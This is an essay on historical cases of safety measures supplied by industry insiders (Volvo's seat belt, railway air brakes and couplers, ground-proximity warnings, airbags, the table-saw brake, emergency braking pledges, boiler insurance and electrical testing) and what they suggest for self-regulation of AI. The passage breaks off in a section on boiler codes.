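# Historical precedents for safety supplied by industry insiders, and what they suggest for AI

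## What it means for an industry to supply its own safety

Many of the safety measures that governments now require began inside the industries that created the danger. Volvo developed the three-point seat belt. Insurance companies used their own inspectors to check steam boilers. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, the operators of American nuclear plants set up an institute to inspect one another. In each case, people who earned their living from a hazardous product made it safer before any law required that particular step.

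In *AI Safety Needs Startups*, an essay from BlueDot, which runs courses on AI risk, Mawby and Landes (2026) argue that companies embedded in the AI industry learn of new hazards early and can build protection into products that customers already buy. They write that history shows such companies "can ship safety in ways that outsiders cannot", but concede that markets price safety badly and that companies without regulation push risk onto everybody else. President Trump voiced a similar idea when six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord in September 2026, saying they understood that "they have to self-police" (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

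### Devices, standards and enforcement

An insider is a company that makes or runs the hazardous product, or a supplier, insurer or trade body that earns its income from the same industry. Regulators, university researchers, campaigners and courts are outsiders. The distinction depends on the source of income, not on expertise or good intentions. A boiler insurer pays out when a boiler explodes, so it has reasons for care that the boiler's maker may lack, but it is still an insider because its premiums come from boiler owners. A start-up that sells monitoring software to AI developers is an insider for the same reason.

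Industry insiders can supply a safety device or method, a standard, or the enforcement of a standard. One company can produce a device, such as a seat belt or a brake, on its own, and its rivals can choose whether to copy it. A standard defines what counts as safe enough, such as how thick a boiler plate must be for a given pressure, and it has little effect until many firms accept it. Enforcement means checking whether firms meet the standard and penalizing those that don't.

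An industry's success in inventing a safety device is weak evidence that it can manage enforcement. An engineer with a good idea and a tolerant employer may be enough to produce a device, but enforcement requires one firm, or a body the firms fund, to impose a loss on another firm, which companies are much less willing to do. Volvo's seat belt, which Mawby and Landes cite, is a device. An AI developer that publishes a good method for catching misuse has also supplied a device, but it remains unclear whether competitors will adopt the method and who would stop a competitor that didn't.

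### Why insiders are well placed, and why they do too little

The case for insiders starts with knowledge. The people who run a plant or deploy a model see the near misses, often years before outsiders do. They employ the engineers who could redesign the product, and they can change a design without waiting for a legislature. They also have the customers, so a safer version reaches users through an ordinary purchase. Andrew King, a management scholar who has studied self-regulation for decades, argues in the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* that firms also span the globe, often have more money than nations, and can set rules where nations cannot.

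None of this gives a firm a reason to spend money on safety. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, starts from the textbook case of a factory that pollutes a river. The damage falls on the fisheries downstream and not on the factory, so a factory that cleaned up voluntarily would take on a cost that its rivals did not, and they could undercut it. In the South Australian lobster fishery described in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, by contrast, fishermen who limit their catch benefit themselves, because they leave more lobsters to breed and so have an easier time catching them later. In most hazardous industries, a large part of the gain from safety goes to workers, neighbours and strangers.

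Customers could in principle close the gap by paying more for safer products, but they usually can't see what they would be paying for. Hardly any buyer can compare probabilities of explosion the way they compare prices. Lenox points out that critics have the same problem. If they can't judge a firm's record or tell it from its competitors', they tend to protest against the largest and most visible company. Publishing accident figures may not help a firm much either, because if its rivals publish nothing, critics can use the figures against it and have no comparison that would show it in a good light.

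If the firms see all this and agree to act together, they face free riding, because each firm benefits from the others' safety spending whether or not it pays its own share. Nash, in a chapter published by the US National Academies on trade associations' environmental codes, observes that a company can get many of the benefits of its trade association's work, such as successful lobbying, without joining. She argues that some associations nevertheless impose codes on their members because the public distrusts their industries. Codes appeared in industries that citizens and government thought untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe.

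A scheme that does attract members may attract the wrong ones, a problem called adverse selection. Outsiders take membership as a sign of care, so it is especially valuable to firms with poor records, and if nobody checks, such firms join and carry on as before. Lenox reports a comparison of four trade-association programmes covering more than 4,000 US firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. In at least one programme the dirtier firms were more likely to join, and in another the cleaner ones were. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who broke the rules. Lenox only speculates that this was the cause, and that caution seems right, since four programmes can differ in many other ways.

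### Shared reputation

Firms have a reason to care about their competitors' safety when the public cannot tell them apart, because an accident at one then damages the reputation of all. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, an executive at Amoco, another oil company, complained of having to "live with the sins of our brothers". Economists describe such a shared reputation as a commons, a resource that every firm uses and any firm can ruin.

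*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) measured how an accident at one chemical firm affected the share prices of others. It covered 92 accidents at US chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, each of which had injured or killed someone. For the five days after each accident, it compared the share prices of other companies with chemical operations with what would be expected from the market's general movement. Before December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their share value. In the years just after Bhopal, it cost them about 1.1 per cent. Over the whole period, the firm that had the accident lost about 1.4 per cent, not much more than the other firms lost after Bhopal.

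Their models explain only one or two per cent of the movement in share prices, as one would expect when so much other news affects them, and Barnett and King do not claim that losses of this size drove firms to organise. But Jarrell and Peltzman, whom they cite, also found in 1985 that one company's recall could hurt its rivals. A drug recall lowered the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals' shares by 1 per cent, and General Motors lost more from a recall at Ford or Chrysler than the company making the recall did.

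Firms that share a reputation have a motive to organise to protect it. They can do this by reducing accidents, but also through plant tours and advertising. The spillover in Barnett and King's data shrank to almost nothing after the chemical industry launched its Responsible Care code, even though other researchers had found that members cut pollution no faster than non-members.

### Ten firms and one safety measure

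Good intentions and a common interest in safety may not be enough to make firms adopt safety measures. In a simple example, ten equal firms split the 100-unit loss from any accident equally, as they roughly would if customers and regulators could not tell them apart. Each firm has a 0.6 probability of causing an accident in a given period, and a safety measure costing 20 units cuts that to 0.1. The measure reduces the industry's expected loss by 50 units, but the firm that buys it saves only 5 of those, which is less than the measure costs.

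The measure reduces the industry's expected loss by (0.6 − 0.1) × 100 = 50, for an outlay of 20. It is plainly worth having. But the firm that buys it bears only a tenth of any loss, so it saves 5 and pays 20. No firm buys. The expected cost to each firm, counting both accidents and the measure, depends on how many adopt:

| Number of firms that adopt | Cost to each adopter | Cost to each non-adopter |
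|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60 |
| One | 75 | 55 |
| Nine | 35 | 15 |
| All ten | 30 | – |

If all ten firms adopted the precaution, each would lose 30, compared with 60 if none did. Yet whatever the others do, each firm is 15 worse off if it adopts. Brookings' *Interdependent Security* describes the same problem among airlines, where each carrier's risk depends partly on how thorough the other carriers are, and firms deciding alone may decline precautions that would leave them all better off.

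If detection is certain, a sanction makes adopting the measure worthwhile when it costs a non-adopting firm more than 15. If inspectors catch only half of the firms that hold out, the sanction has to exceed 30, so a scheme's inspectors matter as much as its penalties. Liability can also make adoption worthwhile. If the law makes the firm at fault bear more than 40 of the 100, cutting its accident probability from 0.6 to 0.1 saves it more than 0.5 × 40 = 20, and it buys the measure out of self-interest.

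With different numbers, an industry could come to supply its own safety in other ways. Firms would adopt a measure costing less than 5 without any pressure. They would also adopt the original measure without pressure in an industry of two equal firms, because each would bear 50 of any loss and save 25. This fits Lenox's observation that the firms that sustained the chemical industry's programme tended to be large and heavily committed to chemicals, with the most to lose if it collapsed.

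The example is also favorable to self-regulation because the ten firms bear the entire loss. Suppose instead that the public bears 70 of it and the industry 30. The measure would still save society 50, but it would save the industry only 15, which is less than the measure costs. Even a trade association with complete control over its members would then have no financial reason to require it. An industry can sometimes solve free riding itself, but solving the problem of harm to outsiders takes a court, a regulator, an insurer, or customers prepared to leave, who can move the cost back to the industry.

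Industries also cannot freely choose their sanctions. Lenox notes that US antitrust law stops firms from jointly boycotting a competitor or raising its costs, and that fines within a trade association may draw scrutiny from competition authorities. A member facing a penalty can also leave, so in practice the main threat is expulsion, which in the example works only if membership is worth more than 15 to the firm. Leading firms can lobby the state to impose their standard on everyone. This deals with free riders but turns the standard into a mandate, and some antitrust experts suspect that leading firms use such standards to force out cheaper rivals.

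### Four questions for every precedent

The historical cases can be compared by asking who created each safety measure, who paid for it and what made its use widespread. Inventors, manufacturers, insurers and trade bodies have different reasons for acting, and the credit often goes to whichever of them made the measure famous. A company may absorb the cost, pass it to customers or charge competitors for a licence, and a measure that pays for itself is weak evidence about measures that don't. Widespread use may result from a low price, a large buyer's insistence, an insurer's refusal to cover firms without the measure, a sanction or a law. If one company fitted a device and the rest ignored it for ten years, the case is a precedent for invention but not for adoption across an industry.

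The fourth question is how anyone knows that the measure worked, and the histories are weakest here. Barnett and King warn against "bad functionalism", which means inferring what an institution achieves from the problem it might have solved, without looking at conditions before and after its creation. A useful answer needs a measured outcome from both periods and preferably a comparison with firms that stayed out, since accidents in many industries were falling anyway. The outcome must also measure safety itself, because a scheme can steady share prices or improve press coverage without preventing any accidents.

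Even careful answers come from a selected sample, because people remember successes like the seat belt, while a device that nobody bought or a code that lapsed after three years leaves few records. In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, published in April 2021 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, Loke tried to search more systematically. Loke collected 20 leads, spent an hour or two on each, and scored them on whether private actors led the effort, whether it addressed harm to third parties and whether it concerned a technology. Seven seemed somewhat similar to AI development, and six of those had enough information to analyse.

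The two most successful efforts came from scientists, not companies. In 1939 and 1940 Leo Szilard and other physicists persuaded colleagues and journals to withhold nuclear research that might have helped Germany, and in 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms. Among the commercial efforts, makers of synthetic DNA agreed to screen orders and customers. Four companies held 80 per cent of that market, and large pharmaceutical firms, whose business they needed, were pressing them to screen. An attempt at self-governance in nanotechnology, where the danger seemed less vivid, failed.

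Loke's count of six is small, but it includes only private actors who coordinate, with little government involvement, on matters not obviously related to profit. That definition excludes a lone manufacturer with an invention and most of what insurers do. Loke also admits that looking for distinct episodes probably missed industries where self-governance developed gradually. The finding bears on the most demanding version of the AI claim, in which competitors jointly restrain themselves to their own disadvantage, and Loke found few precedents for that.

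These industries were also rarely left to themselves. In most cases the prospect of regulation helped start the effort (Szilard's is the exception), and governments usually formalized the rules afterwards. The US government put nuclear secrecy into law in 1946, and the National Institutes of Health made the Asilomar recommendations a condition of funding. Official rules were not always stricter than private ones. After the DNA makers had settled their screening standards, the US Department of Health and Human Services published its own document, which Loke found weaker than either of the private standards.

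## Seat belts, air brakes and other safety devices invented by companies

Companies have invented many of the devices that protect drivers, railway workers and airline passengers, but most of those devices took years to come into general use. Volvo designed a seat belt for its own cars, but the inventor was often a supplier. George Westinghouse sold air brakes to railways, and Don Bateman's employer sold cockpit instruments to airlines. Customers had to decide whether a safer product was worth the money, and adoption was slow or uneven until the law required the devices.

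### Volvo's three-point belt

Nils Bohlin designed ejector seats for the aircraft maker Saab before Volvo hired him, and in 1959 he produced the seat belt that most cars still use. It is a continuous strap with one section running diagonally across the body and another across the lap (Iowa DOT, 2023). When a car hits something, it stops before its occupants do. The strap slows them by pressing on the pelvis, ribs and collarbone, which withstand force better than the belly. It also holds the head and chest back from the steering wheel, which a lap belt alone cannot do. The two sections meet low beside the hip, so the wearer can fasten the belt with one hand and it tends not to ride up.

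Volvo sold the first car with Nils Bohlin's three-point belt, a PV544, on 13 August 1959, according to TheCollector's *How Did Nils Bohlin Change the Auto Industry?* Four days later it filed for a US patent, which it received in 1962. According to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*, another three-point belt already existed, and the office was unsure whether Bohlin's was new.

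The patent allowed Volvo to stop rivals from copying the three-point belt, or to charge them for a licence, until the late 1970s. Volvo let them use the design for free, but they still had to pay for straps, buckles and anchor points, and find customers who wanted belts. Ford and Nash had already offered simpler belts as an option, and The New Economy's *How Nils Bohlin invented the three-point safety belt* attributes those belts' failure to become standard to a lack of public interest.

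US law required belts in new cars from 1968, nine years after Bohlin's design went on sale. Many American cars at first met the rule with separate lap and shoulder straps, although University Volvo's *Automotive History 101*, a dealer's account, describes the law as requiring Bohlin's one-piece belt. Carmakers that chose his design could comply without paying Volvo, their competitor.

Seat belts protect only the people who wear them, and in the early 1980s only about one in seven Americans in front seats did, some fifteen years after a rule required cars to have them. The Australian state of Victoria had made wearing them compulsory in 1970, and New York became the first US state to do so in 1984. About nine in ten Americans now wear one. Laws, publicity campaigns and policing all contributed to the increase, while the belt itself changed very little.

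Volvo provided the early evidence that the belt worked. In 1967 Bohlin published an analysis of 28,000 accidents involving Volvos in Sweden. Unbelted occupants died in crashes across the whole range of speeds, while no belted occupant died in a crash below about 60 miles an hour. Belts reduced injuries by between 40 and 90 per cent, depending on the speed and the type of injury. People who chose to wear a belt in the 1960s were probably more careful drivers than those who didn't, which would make the belt look somewhat more effective than it was. Comparing crashes at similar speeds removes part of that problem, and the difference between belted and unbelted occupants was large.

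The popular claim that the belt has saved a million lives also comes from Volvo. University Volvo's history attributes it to a company estimate that was current when Bohlin died in September 2002. Seven years later, *3-point safety belt from Volvo*, a Volvo Cars release for the belt's fiftieth anniversary, claimed only "many hundreds of thousands". The Swedish patent office also gives hundreds of thousands, citing Volvo's calculations. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* returns to "at least a million".

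Any estimate of the lives saved by seat belts depends on assumptions about how many people wore belts in serious crashes and how much the belts cut their risk. Volvo's account also cites the US road-safety regulator's estimate that belts save more than 11,000 American lives a year, which allows a rough check of Volvo's figure of a million. Forty years at 11,000 would come to 440,000, and the true American total by 2002 must have been well below that, because so few people wore belts for half the period. Most of the million would therefore have to come from other countries. That is possible, but the figure is a manufacturer's estimate with a wide margin of error. It also covers belts in all makes of car and includes the effect of laws that required carmakers to fit belts and people to wear them, so it cannot show how many lives Volvo saved by giving the patent away.

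### Air brakes and automatic couplers

On American freight trains of the 1870s, brakemen ran along the roofs of moving cars and turned a hand brake on each one. To join two cars, a man stood between them, guided an iron link into its socket and dropped a pin through it. Many brakemen fell from the roofs or struck low bridges, and others lost fingers or were killed between the cars.

Devices that removed both jobs already existed. Westinghouse patented his air brake in 1869 and soon improved it so that it failed safely. A pipe of compressed air runs the length of the train, and a drop in its pressure applies the brakes on every car. The driver can lower the pressure, and it also drops if the train breaks in two and the air escapes. Eli Janney, a shop clerk without a railway's backing, patented a coupler in 1873 whose hooked jaws lock when two cars push together, so nobody has to stand between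 them. In the late 1880s the Master Car Builders' Association, the railways' own technical body, adopted Janney's type as its standard.

The endorsement had little immediate effect. Fewer than 8 per cent of cars and engines had automatic couplers in 1889, according to Chest of Books' *Use Of Air Or Train Brakes*, an old railway textbook. Air brakes spread faster on some lines. Stanford University's *Chapter 7*, a set of notes to a railway history, reports that 75 to 80 per cent of Northern Pacific freight cars had them by 1891.

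The railways had to coordinate with each other as well as pay for the equipment. Freight cars travelled over many companies' lines, and an automatic coupler helps only when the next car has a compatible one. Air brakes need an unbroken pipe, so a single car without one cuts off every car behind it. A railway that equipped its own cars gained little until other railways had equipped theirs, and a common standard did not make them spend the money.

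Congress enacted *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, usually called the Safety Appliance Act, on 2 March 1893. From the start of 1898, it required automatic couplers on cars in interstate traffic and enough air-braked cars in each train for the engineer to control its speed without hand brakes. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones Safety* records that the government postponed full effect until 1900 because railways in a depression could not afford to withdraw unequipped cars. A second Act in 1903 covered all vehicles on interstate lines and required power brakes on at least 50 per cent of the cars in a train. By 1910, according to the same textbook, 99.3 per cent of equipment had automatic couplers.

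Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* gives death rates for the men who did this work, with British railways for comparison:

| Deaths per 1,000 workers a year | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American trainmen, coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| American trainmen, braking | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| American trainmen, all causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
| British trainmen, coupling | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
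| British trainmen, all causes | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |

Between 1889 and 1901 the American death rate from coupling fell by 55 per cent and the rate from braking (falls from cars and blows from overhead obstructions) fell by 38 per cent. On British railways, which still coupled by hand, coupling deaths fell by only 21 per cent, so the devices very likely made a difference. It is harder to say how much the Act contributed. By 1895, three years before the original deadline, about half of the American fall in coupling deaths had already occurred, some railways were already fitting the equipment, and the depression had set in.

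The overall death rate among American trainmen fell by only 14 per cent, while the British rate nearly halved. American deaths from causes other than coupling and braking rose from about 3.5 to 4.5 per thousand trainmen. American trainmen died at twice the British rate in 1889 and at more than three times the British rate in 1901. Aldrich blames cheaply built lines and a shortage of signals for the many American derailments and collisions, which couplers could not prevent.

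### The ground-proximity warning

An aircraft in working order can still hit a mountain if its crew lose track of where the ground is. Investigators call this controlled flight into terrain. According to Honeywell Aerospace's *Don Bateman’s Brainchild Still Saving Lives After 50 Years*, it was the leading cause of fatal aircraft accidents in the United States in the late 1960s, when Don Bateman, an engineer at a company that Honeywell later absorbed, began work on an automatic warning.

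Bateman's ground-proximity warning system relies mainly on a radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the ground directly below. A computer calculates how fast the gap is closing and compares that with the aircraft's height, rate of descent and landing configuration. If the combination looks dangerous, a recorded voice says "Pull up!", according to The Spokesman-Review's obituary of Bateman. The warning works even if the crew don't know where they are.

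Figures on how many airlines bought the system early are scarce. In *Don Bateman*, a thread on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, a writer who worked with Bateman on a crash inquiry recalls that the airlines "wanted no part of GPWS". This is one person's memory of events decades earlier, and some airlines may have been keener than he remembers.

The crash was that of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The Boeing 727 was descending in cloud towards Dulles airport near Washington when it hit high ground about 25 miles short of the runway, killing all 92 people on board. According to *Boeing 727-231*, an account by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, the crew had gone down to 1,800 feet before reaching the point where that height was safe. The aircraft carried a simpler device, a horn linked to the radio altimeter. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the horn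 sounded twice, six seconds apart, and the aircraft hit the ground immediately after the second warning.

Before the end of that month, the FAA required large jet and turboprop airliners to carry Bateman's system. Accident investigators had already recommended such equipment, so the crash probably sped up a rule that was coming anyway.

The system's serious weakness was that it measured straight down, so it could barely detect a steep mountainside ahead until the aircraft was nearly there. On 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 strayed off course in the dark near Cali, Colombia. The warning sounded and the crew tried to climb, but they left the speed brakes extended and the aircraft hit a ridge, killing 159 people.

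Bateman already had a working model of a successor, according to the same forum post. The enhanced version combines satellite positioning with a digital map of the world's terrain, so it can check the terrain ahead and warn much sooner. It also shows high ground on a cockpit display. The FAA rule requiring such equipment on most turbine aircraft with six or more passenger seats dates from March 2000, more than four years after Cali, according to *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems*, a guide from the US business-aviation association NBAA.

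Crashes of this type have become rare. Flight Safety Australia's *Don Bateman* puts the rate for scheduled airlines at 1.5 per million departures when Bateman began and 0.15 by 2015, with many of the later crashes in regions that did not require the equipment. An Airbus study cited by NBAA found that the rate fell 89 per cent after 1999, from 0.18 to 0.02 per million flight hours. The warning boxes do not explain the whole decline, because satellite navigation improved over the same years, controllers gained altitude alarms, and joint airline safety teams worked on the problem. The boxes probably explain a good part of it, since later crashes were concentrated where no mandate applied, though those regions also tend to have weaker airports and air traffic control.

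### Airbags and the table-saw brake

American carmakers had a working airbag long before most of their customers could buy one. General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, found few buyers and stopped. When the government tried to require airbags or automatic belts, the industry fought the rule through several administrations. In 1983 the US Supreme Court overturned the Reagan administration's repeal of the requirement and wrote that carmakers had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag".

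The government's next rule, in 1984, would lapse if states containing two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts. Carmakers paid for campaigns to pass such laws, and so helped spread the use of seat belts while trying to avoid another safety device. Too few of the laws qualified, and the rule stayed in force. Chrysler made driver's airbags standard across its American-built cars around 1990, and in 1991 Congress required airbags for both front seats in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

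Some of the industry's objections to airbags had merit. Early airbags inflated hard enough to kill some children and small adults, and in 1997 the regulator allowed gentler ones. But General Motors sold cars with airbags more than twenty years before the law required them in every new car, and most of that delay was due to cost, weak demand and politics.

The table-saw brake never became mandatory. Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented it in 1999. His saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade, which changes when skin touches the teeth because the human body conducts electricity and wood mostly doesn't. A spring then drives an aluminium block into the blade and stops it within a few thousandths of a second, so the user usually gets a nick instead of losing a finger. Gass offered to license the brake to established toolmakers, but they declined, citing the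 cost, the risk of false stops and the need to replace the brake after each firing. He then founded SawStop and sold saws himself.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) began work on a safety standard for table saws in October 2011 and proposed a rule in May 2017. On 20 August 2025, under new leadership, it announced that it would drop the proposal along with several others (CPSC, 2025). It formally withdrew the proposal on 29 September, almost fourteen years after work began (CPSC, 2025).

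CPSC's main stated reason for withdrawing the rule was that it would have required one patented technology and given market power to its foreign owner. Gass had by then sold SawStop to the German group that owns the toolmaker Festool, and the agency claimed to have prevented "a would-be table saw monopoly". The concern was reasonable in principle, but it had become weaker by then. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reports that some of the patents had expired, that SawStop had agreed in February 2024 to share a remaining key patent if the rule passed, and that Altendorf and Felder were selling saws that protected hands by other means. Consumer advocates quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles* called the withdrawals "politics and cruelty" and predicted more amputations. Brakes remain optional on table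 saws sold in the United States.

### Emergency braking, by pledge and by law

Automatic emergency braking is the best recent example of an industry fitting a safety device that the law didn't require. Cameras or radar watch the road ahead, and if a collision is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted, the car warns the driver and then brakes. In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99 per cent of the US market promised to make it standard on nearly all new light vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, brokered the promise. Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, helped to monitor it.

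NHTSA and IIHS, which had brokered the pledge, published each company's progress. In the first update, NHTSA listed four of the 20 makers with automatic emergency braking standard on more than half of their 2017 models. Three years later, ten makers had fitted it to more than 95 per cent of their vehicles and five were still below half, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). Some of the slower makers caught up in the final year, when General Motors went from 73 to 98 per cent and Porsche from 70 to 96. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reported that all 20 had met their commitment.

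The promise covered vehicles up to 8,500 pounds and set a later deadline for heavier ones, which manufacturers equipped less consistently. In 2023, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan fitted the system to every vehicle in the heavier class, Ford to 78 per cent and General Motors to 6 per cent.

The carmakers had also promised only modest performance. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 miles an hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles an hour, or by 5 in both. IIHS research found that systems combining a warning with automatic braking halve rear-end crashes, and the institute expected the pledge to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. But most deaths occur at higher speeds. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the rule Congress ordered in 2021, gives this as a main reason for requiring the systems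 when about 90 per cent of new vehicles already had some form of them.

| | 2016 pledge | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 5 to 10 mph in tests at 12 and 25 mph | Avoid contact at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect and brake, in daylight and in darkness |
| Vehicles covered | 95 per cent of each maker's output, heavier models later | All new light vehicles up to 10,000 pounds |
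| Consequence of failure | Bad publicity | No sale of the vehicle |
| Deadline | August 2023 | September 2029, with a proposal to move it to 2031 |

NHTSA estimates that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The carmakers had kept the pledge, but they challenged the rule in court. Their trade association called the requirement "practically impossible with available technology" (Claims Journal, 2025). The Trump administration opened a review of the rule days after the suit, and in February 2025 the court put the case on hold (National Law Review, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

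On 24 November 2026 the regulator moved towards the industry's position. Despite its headline, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* only proposes a later deadline. The proposal is open for public comment, and the 2029 date remains law until the agency finishes the process. NHTSA argues that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" and that 2025 models still struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in poor light. According to the notice, which Land Line's *NHTSA* quotes, makers might be unable to certify some vehicles and so could not sell them.

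Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and points out that nine in ten new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking. But a car can satisfy the carmakers' voluntary pledge and still fall far short of the rule. The better evidence against the delay is NHTSA's own finding in 2024 that many 2019 and 2020 models had repeatedly avoided both a car and a pedestrian dummy at speeds above those in its existing tests. Still, passing many runs with many models is easier than passing every required test with every model, and unnecessary braking is also dangerous. Land Line reports 18 complaints about Freightliner trucks that braked with nothing in the way, some of them coming to a complete stop in a traffic lane. The dispute is over how long the remaining engineering will take,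 and the carmakers, who know most about that, also have the most to gain from a later date.

### Whether the mandate or the invention deserves the credit

Defenders of industry can reply that a mandate needs a working product to exist first, and these devices largely support them. Congress could require automatic couplers in 1893 because Janney had patented one twenty years earlier, and the FAA could act within weeks of the TWA crash because Bateman's device was ready. American law reflects this by allowing NHTSA to issue only "practicable" standards. The trouble over emergency braking arose where the rule required more than carmakers were reliably delivering.

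Lawmakers can sometimes set a requirement before a product exists to meet it, however. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress ordered a 90 per cent cut in the main pollutants from new cars before any carmaker had a catalytic converter in production. The converters arrived by the 1975 model year, although regulators had to postpone some of the limits. A company is also more willing to pay for development if it expects a law to create customers. Even when a law does depend on an existing product, someone outside the industry can invent it. Carmakers developed many of the car devices, but a shop clerk invented the railway coupler and a lawyer invented the table-saw brake.

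Companies were much less reliable at equipping the last part of the market. NHTSA had seen this earlier with electronic stability control and rear-view cameras, which each reached only about 70 per cent of new vehicles while the agency merely listed them in its consumer ratings. The braking pledge did better and took effect at least six years before the rule will, which is evidence that voluntary agreements can get a basic device into cars quickly. But the pledge had unusual help from a named deadline, published scores for each company, and a regulator's participation. The makers also chose a test that cheap hardware could pass.

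Demand was weak even for seat belts, which protect the people who buy them. NHTSA doubted that consumer ratings would spread pedestrian detection as quickly as they had spread automatic braking for other cars, because pedestrian detection protects people outside the car.

An inventor's commercial choices can also make a mandate easier or harder to pass. Volvo opened its seat belt patent from the start, so governments could require belts without forcing Ford to pay Volvo. SawStop kept control of its patents while it built a business, as small companies often do when larger ones have turned them away, and offered to share the last important one only in 2024. By then the saw rule had been pending for more than twelve years, and its opponents could describe it as a gift to one firm.

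## Boiler codes, electrical testing and inspection by insurers

Insurers can demand safety as a condition of a policy that the customer already wants, while the inventors of air brakes and cockpit warnings had to persuade customers to pay for it. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now called HSB, made such demands of boiler owners after it opened in Connecticut in 1866. From 1894, fire insurers paid for a laboratory, later named Underwriters Laboratories, that did something similar for electrical goods.

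### How an insurer prevents accidents

Insurance moves the cost of an explosion from the boiler's owner to the insurer. The owner may then take less care, so the insurer sends an inspector before it issues a policy and again at intervals. If the inspector finds a thin plate or a stuck safety valve, the insurer can refuse cover, charge more or insist on a repair. An insurer that covers thousands of boilers also learns which defects tend to come before explosions. It can use that knowledge to write a design standard, and can pay for research that would not be worth the cost to any single owner.

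Suppose one boiler in a hundred explodes each year and each explosion costs the insurer $10,000. The insurer must collect $100 a year per boiler to cover its claims. If an inspection costs $20 and halves the risk, claims fall to $50 and the total cost to $70, so an insurer that inspects can undercut one that doesn't by up to $30. The inspecting insurer also turns away the worst boilers, whose owners go to its rival and raise the rival's claims.

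The sum includes only losses that the policy covers. If an explosion kills workers and nobody has to compensate their families, the insurer has no financial reason to pay for precautions that would save only the workers. According to HSB, people who ran factories in the mid-nineteenth century assumed that their boilers would explode and they would lose a worker or two.

HSB grew out of a discussion club that young Hartford businessmen formed in 1857, when American boilers were exploding at a rate of almost one every four days. They reasoned that insurance would give owners a motive to accept inspection and would guarantee its quality, since the insurer would pay for whatever its inspectors missed. By 1869 HSB had 2,500 boilers in its care. When one in Providence was slightly damaged, an inspector went at once and HSB paid for the repair, the company reported in Scientific American's *Steam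 Boiler Inspection and Insurance*.

Inspection seems to have made commercial sense even to insurers that didn't start with it. HSB Canada's *Brief History* says the Canadian company's founding records from 1875 didn't mention preventing accidents by inspection, though this soon became central to the business.

The inspectors' reports gave HSB data that no boiler owner had. Its journal, The Locomotive, published tallies of the defects inspectors found, sorted into types such as fractured plates, defective riveting and overloaded safety valves. One tally in early 1890 came to 8,746 defects. The journal also kept a numbered list of boiler explosions across the country, including one on a threshing engine that killed the engine's owner in Dakota in October 1889.

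HSB could inspect only the boilers of owners who chose to buy a policy. The 1869 Scientific American article *Boiler Explosions* complained that boilers on land outnumbered those on water by hundreds to one, yet had almost no state supervision. It called for compulsory inspection, paid for by licence fees from the owners.

### Testing electrical goods

Electric lighting created a fire hazard that insurers did not yet understand. In 1893 they had William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, examine the wiring at the Chicago world's fair. The next year insurers' associations gave him money for a small testing laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories.

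A manufacturer sends the laboratory a switch, lamp or fuse, and engineers test whether it overheats, sparks or gives shocks. If it passes, the manufacturer may put the laboratory's label on the product. Inspectors then visit the factory to check that the goods made there match the sample, because a company could otherwise submit a good sample and sell worse goods.

Fire insurers gave the label its commercial value. Most property owners needed fire insurance, often because their mortgage lender required it, and an insurer could charge more to cover a building full of untested equipment, or refuse to cover it. Insurers also helped write the National Electrical Code, a set of wiring rules first published in 1897 that many cities and states later made law. Federal workplace rules now bar employers from using many kinds of equipment unless a recognised laboratory has certified it.

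Testing fees from manufacturers eventually replaced the insurers' subsidy, so the laboratory was funded by the companies whose products it judged. It still had a reason to be strict, because its label would have been worthless if insurers and city inspectors had distrusted it. It is hard to say how many fires the label prevented, because wiring methods and building rules changed over the same decades and electricity spread to many more homes.

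### One boiler code in place of many

Boiler makers shared a specification a generation before they were subject to a uniform law. In *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, Brennan traces the specification to the Hartford Standards, which HSB developed in 1888. The American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted them the following year as its Uniform Steam Boiler Specifications, but no authority required anyone to follow them.

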